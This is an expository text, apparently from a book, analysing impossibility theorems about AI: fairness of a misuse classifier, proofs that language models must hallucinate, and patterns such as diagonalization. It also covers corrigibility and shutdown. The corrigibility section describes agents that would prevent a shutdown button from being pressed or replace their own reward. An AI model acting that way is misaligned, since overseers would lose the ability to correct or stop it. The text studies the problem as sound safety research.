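The identity also applies to a classifier that looks for users who misuse an AI model, for example to write malicious software. Suppose that 2 per cent of users in country A and 0.5 per cent in country B do this, and that the classifier has a PPV of 80 per cent and an FNR of 20 per cent in both. These rates are invented for illustration. For every 100,000 users in each country, the results are:

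| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who misuse the model | 2,000 | 500 |
| Misusers flagged | 1,600 | 400 |
| Honest users flagged | 400 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 0.41% | 0.10% |

An honest user in country A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in country B, but the false positive rates differ by only 0.3 percentage points, well within a 5-point margin. Such a margin is nearly useless when misuse is this rare, and the company would do better to compare ratios or count the honest users affected.

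If the company gave country B the same error rates as country A, the classifier would flag about 400 honest users there as well as the 400 misusers. A flag in country B would then be right only half the time, and honest users in country A would be no better off. The company would do better to lower the false positive rate in country A to 0.10 per cent while still catching 80 per cent of misusers. The PPV there would rise to 94 per cent, so flags would still be more reliable in one country than the other, but nobody would be worse off. This requires better evidence about users in country A, which the company may not have.

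Which inequality matters more depends on what happens after a flag. If the company suspends flagged accounts automatically, honest users have the most reason to care about the false positive rate. If a person reviews each flag first, a false alarm does less harm to the user, and the PPV determines how much of the reviewers' time is wasted.

In practice, the company wouldn't know the true rates of misuse. If it finds misuse mainly by following up flags, it will count the misusers it misses as honest. If it investigates users in country A more closely, it will find more misuse there, which will seem to justify the closer attention. Checking a random sample of users equally carefully in both countries would avoid these problems. A sample of 10,000 users in country B would contain about 50 misusers, enough to estimate the base rate to within about 0.14 percentage points, but reviewers would have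 to read the conversations of about 9,950 honest people.

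## Whether language models must hallucinate

Calibration can conflict with truthfulness as well as with equal error rates. A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible statement that is false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

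Several authors have tried to prove that language models must hallucinate. One proof uses diagonalization, another counts rare facts, and a third treats the parts of a model as competing bidders. The theorems differ in what they mean by hallucination and in how much they explain, though the papers' titles suggest the same conclusion.

### A truth built to contradict the models

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a program that returns a string for every input string. A function f gives the one correct answer f(s) to each string s, and a model hallucinates if any of its answers differs from f's.

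Suppose we list a collection of models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and list all strings as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Let the correct answer f(sᵢ) be any string other than hᵢ(sᵢ), such as the one after it in the list. Each model hᵢ is then wrong about sᵢ. This is the earlier diagonal table, with models as rows and questions as columns. If we instead make f(sᵢ) differ from every answer that h₀ through hᵢ give to sᵢ, each model makes infinitely many errors. Model h₅, for example, is wrong about s₅ and every later string.

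The argument requires a collection of models that a program can list. Xu and colleagues say that one such collection includes every existing language model, because existing models all run in polynomial time. If a program can list the collection, a program can also compute f, so some model outside the list gets every answer right. For models in general, the theorem considers each model separately and constructs an f for which that model gives a wrong answer.

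This result has very little bearing on ordinary questions. If s₇ is "What is the capital of France?" and h₇ outputs "Paris", the construction makes some other answer "correct". Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, so nobody can eliminate hallucination in reality either. But they have shown only that every model would be wrong under some possible set of correct answers, and the actual correct answers don't depend on what models output.

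They also list real problems that models can't solve. Writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes exponential time, so a model with a polynomial time limit must fail when n is large. No program can always decide whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another. These failures follow from older theorems about computation, and they don't explain why a model gets someone's birthday wrong.

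### Infinitely many errors that almost never occur

An infinite set of errors can have a tiny probability. Suppose we pick a positive whole number at random, so that 1 has probability ½, 2 has probability ¼, and so on. Infinitely many numbers are greater than 20, but the chance of picking one of them is less than one in a million.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, use this to answer the diagonal proof. They accept a stronger version of it, in which there is a single ground truth for which every possible model gets infinitely many questions wrong. They then prove that enough training data can still make the probability of an error as small as we like. The training questions must come from the same distribution as users' questions, and the training answers must all be acceptable. They assume nothing about the ground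 truth, which may even be uncomputable.

Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program that memorizes every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty string for any other question. With enough training data, nearly every question a user asks is already in it. But with 27 symbols, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and in the worst case the program needs more examples than that. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method does much better without assumptions about language, and they don't recommend using their program.

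The theorem is still a good rebuttal. The diagonal proof applies equally to a model that almost never errs and one that errs all the time, so it can't explain the mistakes users encounter.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a minimum rate of hallucination for calibrated models. The result covers arbitrary facts that a model can't work out from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, but not systematic facts that follow from rules, such as sums.

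The proof relies on an estimate by Turing of how much a sample has missed. Suppose the training data contain n facts drawn independently, and each fact y has probability p(y). The chance that the next fact drawn is new is, on average,

Σ p(y)(1 − p(y))ⁿ.

The expected number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n, is

Σ p(y)(1 − p(y))ⁿ⁻¹.

When the number of draws n is large, the chance that the next fact is new almost equals the share of draws whose fact appears only once. If that share is 20 per cent, the next fact has about a 20 per cent chance of being new.

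Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it produces with any given probability appear, on average, with that same frequency in the text it learned from. About 20 per cent of such a model's output must be statements that were not in its training data. Nearly all of these are false, because false unseen statements far outnumber true ones and the model has no way to separate the two. A model could also be calibrated by giving some facts in its training data the same low probability as unseen statements, but it would then produce even more unseen statements.

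With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

hallucination rate ≥ m − c − 300 · (facts/falsehoods) − 7/√n.

Here m is the share of facts seen once, and c measures miscalibration. The theorem assumes that each document contains at most one fact and that the training data contain no errors. It also assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency.

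Kalai and Vempala also prove a much weaker version without the assumption about frequency. Its third term is n times larger, so with 100 million training documents it is useful only if falsehoods outnumber facts by more than 30 billion to one. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version becomes vacuous once the training data are large enough.

Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates at a rate of about m or less, so nobody can improve the bound much in general. They note that the bound does not explain why models invent books and articles, because the title of a real one usually appears in many places. These errors must have other causes, such as a model being too small to store every title.

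### Producing text and judging it

There are 364 wrong birthdays for each person, so the third term of the bound is 300/364, or about 0.82, which makes the bound useless for a rate of 20 per cent. Kalai and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem with a more general argument that also allows for questions and for "I don't know" as an answer.

They begin with the task of judging whether a statement is valid. Half the test cases are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random. We can use a language model as the judge by accepting a statement if the model produces it with a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Let V be the number of valid statements and w the judge's error rate. Kalai and colleagues prove that

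share of output that is false ≥ 2w − V/E − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model produces statements the judge accepts and how often such statements occur in the training distribution.

Each kind of test case makes up half the total, so 2w is the share of valid text that the judge rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts. The model produces each accepted error with a probability above 1/E, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model produces an accepted error. The share of valid text rejected is at most δ more than the probability that the model produces a rejected statement. Valid rejected statements make up at most V/E of the model's output, because each has a probability of at most 1/E. The other rejected statements are errors. Adding the two bounds gives the formula.

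For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues then prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, E is now the number of wrong answers to each question, and s is the share of examples that are the only one to answer their question. With 100 million examples, s = 0.2 and E = 364, a calibrated model is wrong at least

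0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18,

or 18 per cent, of the time. With only a million examples, the minimum falls to about 8 per cent, because the sample says less about how much it has missed.

A judge can also do badly because the model is poor. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. A trigram model completing "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of" uses only the words "out of", so it can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. A model that uses more of the preceding text doesn't have this problem, but it still can't work out a birthday that its training data never mention.

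The argument resembles base-rate averaging, since calibration fixes a total that the model has to match. It also relies on underdetermination, because the training data are consistent with many birthdays for a person they don't mention.

### How well the counting bound holds up

Models are often well calibrated after pretraining, in which they learn to predict a large body of text. If a model gives the statements above the threshold too much or too little probability in total, rescaling their probabilities improves its predictions, so pretraining tends to reduce δ. Kalai and colleagues point to GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after further training. They therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no further training. Kalai and Vempala also say that their theorem doesn't make hallucination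 inevitable, despite their paper's title.

Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), using simple models that predict each word from the few before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 50 per cent. It stayed well below that share, which the bound allows because miscalibration rose too. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 per cent of the data, made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved the hallucination rate.

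These simulations support the predicted direction, but they don't show how much of a large model's hallucination comes from rare facts. This is hard to measure because the same fact can appear in many wordings, and Kalai and Vempala warn that their kind of calibration is intractable to compute for many models. *Innovation* derives further lower bounds, and *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) applies the framework to what models can discover. Neither is a substitute for directly comparing a large model's error rates with how often each fact appears in its training data.

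### A model's parts as competing sources

In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) examines how a model combines knowledge from its internal components, such as attention heads. He lists four desirable properties: the components report their knowledge truthfully, the answer expresses no more confidence than they supply, every relevant component contributes, and the answer is the best the available knowledge supports.

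He proves three separate theorems about conflicts among such properties:

| Setting | When the conflict arises | What the proof uses |
|---|---|---|
| Components with independent private knowledge bid to influence the answer | They compete over a fact they all hold | The Green–Laffont theorem on truthful bidding |
| Components give probabilities, scored by their accuracy | They give different probabilities to the word that actually occurs | Jensen's inequality, on averages of curved functions |
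| A transformer, the usual design for language models, adds up its components' scores for each word | Always, under the chosen accounting | A property of the formula that turns scores into probabilities |

Suppose two components assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to the word that occurs, and the model averages them to 0.65. A standard penalty for a forecast is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. The components' penalties are about 0.11 and 0.92, which average 0.51, but the combined forecast's penalty is only 0.43. The difference of 0.08 is the kind of "excess confidence" that the second theorem concerns, and it disappears if the two components agree. The combined forecast has done better than its components did on average, and no false statement is involved.

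The third theorem depends even more on how we count the model's components. Suppose a model is choosing between two words and every component gives both a score of zero, so the model gives each word a probability of one half. If we count two components, their separate penalties add up to 2 ln 2 while the model's penalty is ln 2, a gap of ln 2. If we count three, the gap is 2 ln 2, although the model's output is the same. Karpowicz acknowledges that the gap changes with how we divide up the model and that it doesn't show whether an answer is false.

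Karpowicz's main example is a question about the outcome of trade talks between two countries. The model has information that the talks took place but not about how they ended. It could invent an agreement, or it could describe the talks and say it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz suggests that users may find the second answer unsatisfying. Yet that answer is truthful and uses all the relevant information the model has, so it seems to be the best one the model can support. There is a conflict only if "best" includes pleasing people who want a definite answer.

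Karpowicz compares his results with those of Gödel, Heisenberg and Arrow, but says these are analogies that play no part in the proofs. He also says he hasn't shown that every model or every query must fail. The theorems describe trade-offs in particular models of how components interact, which is a much weaker claim than the paper's title suggests.

### Saying "I don't know"

Like a safety checker, a language model can avoid false statements by declining to answer. Xu and colleagues accept this in their discussion, although their formal definition counts any answer other than f's as a hallucination. They also say their theorem doesn't apply to models that can consult outside sources, such as a database.

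The counting bound shows roughly how many questions a model leaves unanswered if it avoids the bound this way. Suppose a program memorizes its training data and says "I don't know" to any other question. If the data are correct, it never gives a wrong birthday. In the example where 20 per cent of the training examples each answer a question that no other example answers, it declines to answer about 20 per cent of new questions. It avoids the bound because it is miscalibrated, saying "I don't know" much more often than its training text does.

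On mathematical questions, abstaining has a limit that more data can't remove. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers a program that always stops and answers "yes", "no" or "don't know". If T is a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, the program can't answer correctly about every statement that T proves or refutes, even if it may say "don't know" about every statement that T leaves open.

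A short proof uses the diagonal lemma, which gives a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "the program answers 'no' to ψ". If the program answers "no", T can prove this by a step-by-step derivation of the program's run, so T proves ψ and the right answer was "yes". If the program gives any other answer, T can prove that too, so T refutes ψ and the right answer was "no".

A program can avoid wrong answers if it is allowed to run forever on some questions. It searches for a proof and a refutation at the same time, answers correctly whenever it finds one, and never stops if neither exists. A program can also avoid wrong answers on some restricted subjects. For example, arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is decidable, so a program can answer every question about it correctly. Imamura says that the theorem concerns the worst case and is not an estimate of how often real models hallucinate.

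Producing a narrower range of statements doesn't always help either. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies algorithms that see examples from an unknown language, meaning a set of strings, and must produce more strings from it. For any hallucination rate above zero, the paper constructs a collection of languages for which no algorithm can achieve a lower rate, however little of the language the algorithm covers. This worst-case theorem does give a rate, but the rate applies to the constructed collection and isn't an estimate for English.

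Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a small chance of being right improves the expected score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a model is 80 per cent sure, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should decline. To benefit from this rule, the model must still be able to judge when it is likely to be wrong.

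### What the different proofs explain

Different proofs of the same theorem can make us more confident in it, but these proofs don't support one another in that way because they define hallucination differently:

| | Diagonal proof | Counting proof | Aggregation proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination means | Any answer that differs from f's | A plausible falsehood | More confidence than the components supplied |
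| Rate of false statements | None given | At least about the share of facts seen once, if the model is calibrated | None given |
| Cause | Someone chooses the truth to contradict the model | Predicting text well when many facts are too rare to learn | Combining components under a chosen accounting rule |
| Effect of more data | Doesn't remove the errors | Reduces the minimum if fewer facts appear once | No prediction |
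| Suggested remedy | Outside information or refusing to answer | Declining to answer and changing how tests are scored | Checking answers against outside evidence |

The counting proof is the most useful to a developer because it identifies which facts a model risks getting wrong, and its prediction can be tested. If a calibrated model made few errors about arbitrary facts that mostly appear once in its training data, at least one of the proof's assumptions would have to be false for that model.

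Karpowicz's suggested check could also be useful, whatever one thinks of his theorems. A program can sometimes verify that an answer follows from given evidence, even when nothing inside the model can show that the answer is true. The check can still pass a false answer if the evidence is wrong, and it rejects any true answer that the evidence doesn't support.

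## Which patterns carry over to new requirements

The cases so far give these answers to the four questions about an impossibility theorem:

| Proof pattern | Witness | What the theorem quantifies over | Cheapest escape | What the alignment reading adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonalization | A program that does the opposite of what its checker predicts | Every program of some kind | Let the checker answer "don't know" | People need to check programs they didn't choose |
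| Underdetermination | Two hypotheses that predict the same evidence | Every method that uses only that evidence | Collect another kind of evidence, or assume something about people | Both hypotheses could be true, and the difference matters |
| Pivotal voter | Sets of ballots that change one voter at a time | Every possible set of rankings | Weaken independence | Training on human feedback works like an election |
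| Base-rate averaging | Any two groups with different base rates | Every scoring method, for one population at a time | Accept small differences | Unequal error rates are unfair |

The averaging proof is the easiest to carry over because it applies to nearly any comparison of two groups. To apply any of the other three to a new requirement, one has to show that the proof's witness can occur there.

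### Whether the patterns are really one

Researchers have long conjectured that the theorems of Gödel and Arrow are related. *Recasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as Gödelian Incomputability* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) describes both in one framework. If all the patterns were versions of one argument, they might not need separate conditions.

The framework begins with an encoding, any function that assigns codes to expressions. In logic, the expressions are formulas and the codes are their numbers. In voting, an expression is a complete set of ballots, and its code is the group ranking that the voting rule produces. A formula can be recovered from its number, but many sets of ballots produce the same ranking, so the voting encoding loses information.

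The framework also needs a way to apply an expression to a code. In logic, we put the code number into a formula, as in the diagonal lemma. In voting, we choose one voter and merge the group ranking into that voter's ballot, turning disagreements into ties. If the voter ranks A, B, C and the group ranks B, A, C, the merged ballot has A and B tied above C. A fixed point is an expression that this operation leaves unchanged, such as Gödel's sentence in logic. In voting, if every set of ballots is a fixed point, the group never contradicts the chosen voter, who is therefore a dictator.

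According to Livson and Prokopenko, in both theorems no expression can show from two codes whether the encoded expressions contradict each other. In logic, the candidate is the formula for "is provable", and Gödel's sentence rules it out if the system is complete. In voting, two sets of ballots contradict each other if every voter reverses at least one strict preference between them. Livson and Prokopenko prove that any rule with unanimity, independence and no dictator produces a cycle for each of two contradictory sets of ballots. Their framework gives both cycles the same code, so no computation on the codes can distinguish the two elections.

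This argument takes Arrow's theorem as an input, since the proof needs the two cycles before it can apply the framework. The last step also looks more like underdetermination than diagonalization, because it relies on two cases with the same evidence. Livson and Prokopenko acknowledge that fixed points have opposite effects in the two fields. In logic, a fixed point rules out the expression they are looking for, but in voting, a dictator whom the group always copies exactly makes it possible. They also use "incomputable" in a special sense, because an ordinary program can work out everything about an election with finitely many voters and options.

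The shared property doesn't single out the rules that Arrow's theorem forbids, either. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and the two then swap ballots. Both have reversed all their preferences, but any rule that ignores who cast which ballot gives the same result as before. The Borda count is such a rule, so no expression can detect the contradiction from its results. Yet the Borda count meets all of Arrow's conditions except independence.

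So far, the framework therefore offers mainly a common vocabulary. Livson and Prokopenko do prove a new result about voting in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025). If a rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity, some ballots produce a cycle through every option. Someone who gives up transitivity therefore can't assume that cycles will be limited to a few unimportant options. This result is useful, but it concerns rankings and its proof uses nothing from logic.

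Older work they cite connects voting with computation more directly. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that a rule can meet Arrow's conditions without a dictator if there are infinitely many voters. Reiju Mihara showed in 1997 that no such rule is computable.

### What each pattern needs

A diagonalization proof needs a judge that must always answer, and answer correctly, and a system that can run the judge and do the opposite of what it predicts. If the judge predicts whether the system will take some action, the system can respond in only four ways: always take it, never take it, do what the judge predicts, or do the opposite. In each of the first three cases, at least one prediction comes true, so only a system that does the opposite leaves the judge with no correct answer.

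The self-reference can also go through another person's beliefs. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) analyses a paradox about two people who reason about each other. Bob *assumes* a statement about Ann if the states of mind he considers possible for her are exactly those in which the statement is true. Let q be the statement that, in at least one of the states Ann considers possible for Bob, he considers her actual state possible. Suppose that Ann considers at least one state possible for Bob, and that he assumes "not q" in every state she considers possible for him.

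If "not q" is true of Ann, Bob considers her actual state possible in each of these states, so q is true. If q is true, Bob considers her actual state possible in at least one of them. He considers only "not q" states possible, so "not q" is true. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no model of the two people can include this state of Ann's. Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler, who discovered the paradox, also built a model in which people can assume any statement from a language without negation. Abramsky and Zvesper explain that this works because nobody can express the "opposite" that the proof requires without negation. They also extend the argument to longer chains of people, so in this case a general account of diagonalization did lead to new results.

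An underdetermination argument needs a rival hypothesis that fits all the evidence and is credible. A proof can show that the rival fits, but usually not that it is credible. The theory that Ben hates everything he chooses fits his behaviour perfectly, but nobody believes it, so the useful response is to state the assumption that rules it out. The theory that an AI agent relies on the guardrails in its test layouts, rather than avoiding lava, is credible, so the useful response is to collect different evidence.

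A pivotal-voter proof needs several inputs that can be combined in any way, an independence condition that lets us compare two options while the rankings of the others change, and a result that ranks every pair. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) points out that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply if rankings may leave some pairs unranked. For example, a rule could rank x at least as high as y exactly when every voter does. This rule is transitive, respects unanimity and independence, and has no dictator, but it leaves all three pairs in the Condorcet cycle unranked. *Graph Aggregation* also reports a variant of Arrow's theorem for incomplete rankings that must have a best or a worst option. Designers of an AI system will often want a best option because the system has to do something.

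The averaging pattern carries over only when the requirements constrain one total in two ways and the groups have the relevant property at different rates. In the fairness theorem, calibration and balance both constrain a group's total score. If new requirements constrain the total in only one way, averaging can't show that they conflict.

### Corrigibility

A corrigible AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed five requirements for such a system. It should shut down when asked, build only successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its goal. It should not stop people from pressing the shutdown button or try to get the button pressed.

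*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) considers whether anyone could check an agent after an attacker has changed it. It proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent might ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the same reduction as the one for safety checkers, with an agent that runs an arbitrary program P and violates corrigibility if P halts.

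This agent can meet the condition for diagonalization without running its judge directly, because P can be any program, including one that runs the judge on this very agent. The reduction works if the agents can run arbitrary programs for an unlimited time.

Nayebi then supposes that an oversight method supplies answers that no ordinary program can compute, and he concludes that it still can't certify safety for all time. His result depends on letting the agents consult the same source of answers, so that the judged system can run its judge. If the agents were ordinary programs and the overseer could solve the halting problem, the overseer could check safety by asking whether a search for violations would ever find one.

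The objection that builders choose which program to check is weaker in Nayebi's setting, because an attacker might choose a program to defeat the checker. But defenders don't have to predict what the altered agent will do. They can compare its code with the approved version and refuse to run it if the two differ. That comparison doesn't help if the agent is supposed to change its own code.

Nayebi's remedy is to check only a limited number of steps, which makes the question decidable if each step takes limited time. He also claims that a randomized program can answer it quickly and without revealing private data such as the agent's weights.

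The claim about speed seems too strong, because Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with exactly zero probability of a violation. Suppose an agent picks random truth values for the variables in a long logical formula and commits a violation only if those values make the formula true. The checker would then have to determine whether any values make the formula true, and no known method, even a randomized one, does this quickly for every formula.

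The undecidability theorem is a reason for designers to check an agent at intervals and to detect unauthorized changes. It doesn't show that corrigible agents are hard to build, and Nayebi proposes a way to build one.

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley took a different approach, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes. An agent can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it, and each choice affects the chance of a shutdown. U is the gamble the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and P is the gamble it expects if someone does. Thornley proves that an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers U to P, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers P to U.

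He makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that it plans by working backwards from its later choices. He also assumes that it obeys a weakened form of decision theory's independence axiom, which is a rule about gambles and is unrelated to Arrow's condition of the same name.

To illustrate the main step, suppose the chance of a press is 1 per cent if the agent prevents it, 50 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone and 99 per cent if the agent presses it. Preventing the press then gives the agent its best chance, 99 per cent, of getting U, which it prefers.

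Thornley's proof fits none of the four patterns, because the agent doesn't contradict a judge, no evidence is missing, and there are no voters or groups to compare. It starts from axioms about preference and works out what an agent that obeys them would do, so the result applies even to simple agents whose programs anyone could check.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't prefer either gamble, but a small change can end exact indifference. If the agent is indifferent between U and P, improving U by a dollar makes it prefer U and prevent the press. Thornley has proposed giving agents incomplete preferences instead. Such an agent would prefer the improved U to the original but still have no preference between either version and P, so small improvements wouldn't give it a reason to interfere.

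Another way around the impossibility result is to reward the agent for the action itself. In Thornley's model, the three actions matter only because they change the chance of a shutdown. Nayebi's design instead rewards waiting for human approval. It combines five scores, for deference, keeping the shutdown switch working, truthfulness, caution and usefulness. The scores are weighted so that an agent can't make up for failing to wait by doing better at the task. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best policy always waits and tells the truth.

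Nayebi also proves that no agent that maximizes a single reward can meet all five requirements in every environment. In one environment, an action permanently replaces the agent's reward with a constant more than twice as large as anything it could otherwise earn. His own design adds the five scores into a single weighted total, so it would seem to face the same problem if an action could replace that total, though the one-round game includes no such action. His guarantee for several rounds also requires wide gaps between the weights. If the agent values a reward one step ahead at least half as much as an immediate one, no choice of weights is enough, so Nayebi caps the rewards.

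### Explanations of a model's output

Feature attribution methods explain a model's output by giving each input a share of the credit. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. Both are also linear, so the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that any complete and linear method can fail to beat random guessing when people use it to infer how a model behaves. The theorem requires only a moderately rich class of models, such as neural networks.

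A model with one input shows the problem. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by income, in thousands of dollars, and the baseline is an income of zero:

| | Income 0 | Income 40 | Income 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Score from model 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

For an applicant who earns 40, a complete method must give income a share of 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 under either model. She wants to know whether earning slightly more would help. It would under model 1 but not under model 2, yet the explanation is the same for both. Suppose someone who sees the figure 0.30 answers "yes" with probability q. That answer is right with probability q for model 1 and 1 − q for model 2. The two probabilities add up to 1 for any q, as they would if the person ignored the figure and tossed a coin.

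This is underdetermination, and the first condition holds because the two models give identical explanations. Whether the rival is credible depends on the type of model. A neural network could easily produce either row. If the bank uses a straight-line formula, the score must rise by 0.30/40 = 0.0075 for every thousand dollars, which rules out model 2. Averaging doesn't apply, because completeness fixes the total of the shares only once.

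The bank can settle the question by entering an income of 41 into the model, so this problem is much milder than inferring Ben's goals. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend first deciding exactly what we want to know about the model, because running it many times can then work better than more complex attribution methods. The theorem is more serious for the applicant, who may receive the explanation but can't run the model.

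### One objective for many people

Some impossibility theorems concern the objective that an AI system should pursue on behalf of a whole population. Eckersley (2018), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, takes these from population ethics, the part of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. A well-known argument by Derek Parfit shows how they work. Consider three populations, with a number for how well each person's life goes:

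| Population | People |
|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 100 |
| A+ | The same 100 people at 100, and another 100 at 20 |
| B | The 200 people of A+, all at 70 |

Population A+ is population A plus extra people whose lives are worth living, added at no cost to anyone in A. Adding them doesn't seem to make things worse, so A+ seems at least as good as A. B has the same people as A+, with more total welfare and perfect equality, so B seems better than A+. But many people think A is better than B. No transitive ranking can agree with all three judgements. If we give up the last one and repeat the steps, we eventually have to prefer an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living to A.

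Brcic and Yampolskiy classify the theorems of population ethics as tradeoffs, alongside Arrow's. But Parfit's argument isn't a pivotal-voter proof, because it has no ballots and no independence condition. Its witness is just three populations, and the contradiction follows directly by transitivity. Like Thornley's theorem, it fits none of the four patterns.

Eckersley concludes that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense. He suggests uncertain objectives instead, either an incomplete ranking of outcomes or a probability distribution over complete rankings. He shows that the impossibility theorems then become lower bounds on how uncertain the system must be. In Parfit's example, every complete ranking violates at least one of the three judgements. The probabilities of violating each one must therefore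 add up to at least 1, so at least one judgement has at least a one-in-three chance of being violated.

A system that assigns probabilities to several rankings still faces the conflict when it has to act. If it attaches numbers to the outcomes in each ranking and maximizes the average, it has a single objective again. That objective may be better because it reflects several moral views, but it still ranks A, A+ and B, so it must violate one of the judgements.

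The argument also applies only to systems that choose between populations of different sizes. An adviser on climate policy may have to do this, since such policies affect who will be born, but a chatbot that ranks answers to a coding question doesn't. Parfit's argument fits two of Eckersley's examples, medical decision support and autonomous weapons, less well because these systems affect which existing people survive, while the step from A to A+ adds people who would otherwise never exist. Arrow's theorem still applies if the designers of these systems want to combine people's rankings into one.

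Leaving the ranking incomplete avoids the contradiction, because the system can treat A+ as neither better nor worse than A. But incompleteness creates another problem, which also affects Thornley's proposal. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that two plausible axioms conflict if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options. The independence axiom of decision theory requires an agent that prefers x to y to also prefer a chance of x to the same chance of y, all else equal. Negative Dominance allows an agent to prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second.

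For example, suppose a system scores outcomes separately for health and freedom, and prefers one option to another exactly when its average score is higher on both. One option gives 4 on each for certain. The other depends on a coin toss, where heads gives 10 for health and 0 for freedom, and tails gives the reverse. The coin toss averages 5 on each, so the system prefers it. But if the system knew how the coin would land, it would not prefer the toss in either case, because each result is worse than the certain option on one of the two scores.

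## Signs that an impossibility result is trivial

Philosophers and logicians call some impossibility theorems "triviality results" because the theorems show that only a degenerate case meets the requirements. The term is not a criticism. When people dismiss a theorem as trivial, they usually mean that it tells us nothing new about its subject, and a theorem can be trivial in one sense but not the other.

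### Theorems that leave only a trivial case

The philosopher David Lewis published the best-known triviality result in 1976, then restated and extended it in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* (1986). It concerns sentences such as "if the die lands even, it lands six". A natural rule is that the probability of this sentence equals the probability of a six given an even number, which is 1/3. Suppose the rule holds for everyone's beliefs, including those of a person who has just learned something. The sentence has a probability of 1 if she learns that the die landed six, and 0 if she learns that it didn't. Before she learns either, its probability must therefore be 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0 = 1/6, which contradicts the rule. The same problem arises for anyone who considers at least three incompatible things possible, so the rule works only for people who are uncertain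 about almost nothing.

The only voting rules that satisfy the other conditions in Arrow's theorem are dictatorships, which are easy to set up but unacceptable. When base rates differ, only perfect predictors meet all the criteria in the fairness theorem, and these would be welcome but don't exist.

Such results can be informative. Lewis's result ruled out what he called the "nicest explanation" of how people use "if", and the objections to it showed which assumptions mattered. One objection was that "it isn't a six" is too unspecific to be everything someone learns, so Lewis gave a proof that uses only fully specific pieces of evidence. Another was that sensible people are never completely certain of their evidence, so he gave a proof in which evidence raises a probability only part of the way to 1. He acknowledged that his proofs don't apply when "if" means different things for people with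 different beliefs. *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context* (Bacon 2014) develops a consistent version of the rule in which the meaning of "if" depends on the evidence under discussion.

### Five signs that a theorem tells us little

A theorem about AI can be valid, and even hard to prove, yet add nothing to what we know about AI. A reader can look for five signs of this without checking every line of the proof.

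One sign that an impossibility result is trivial is that its proof works equally well for harmless programs or for people. We can check this by replacing the AI system with a person or an ordinary program and seeing whether any step fails. For example, Panigrahy and Sharan's argument about an accurate AI system also works for a person who is never wrong about programs.

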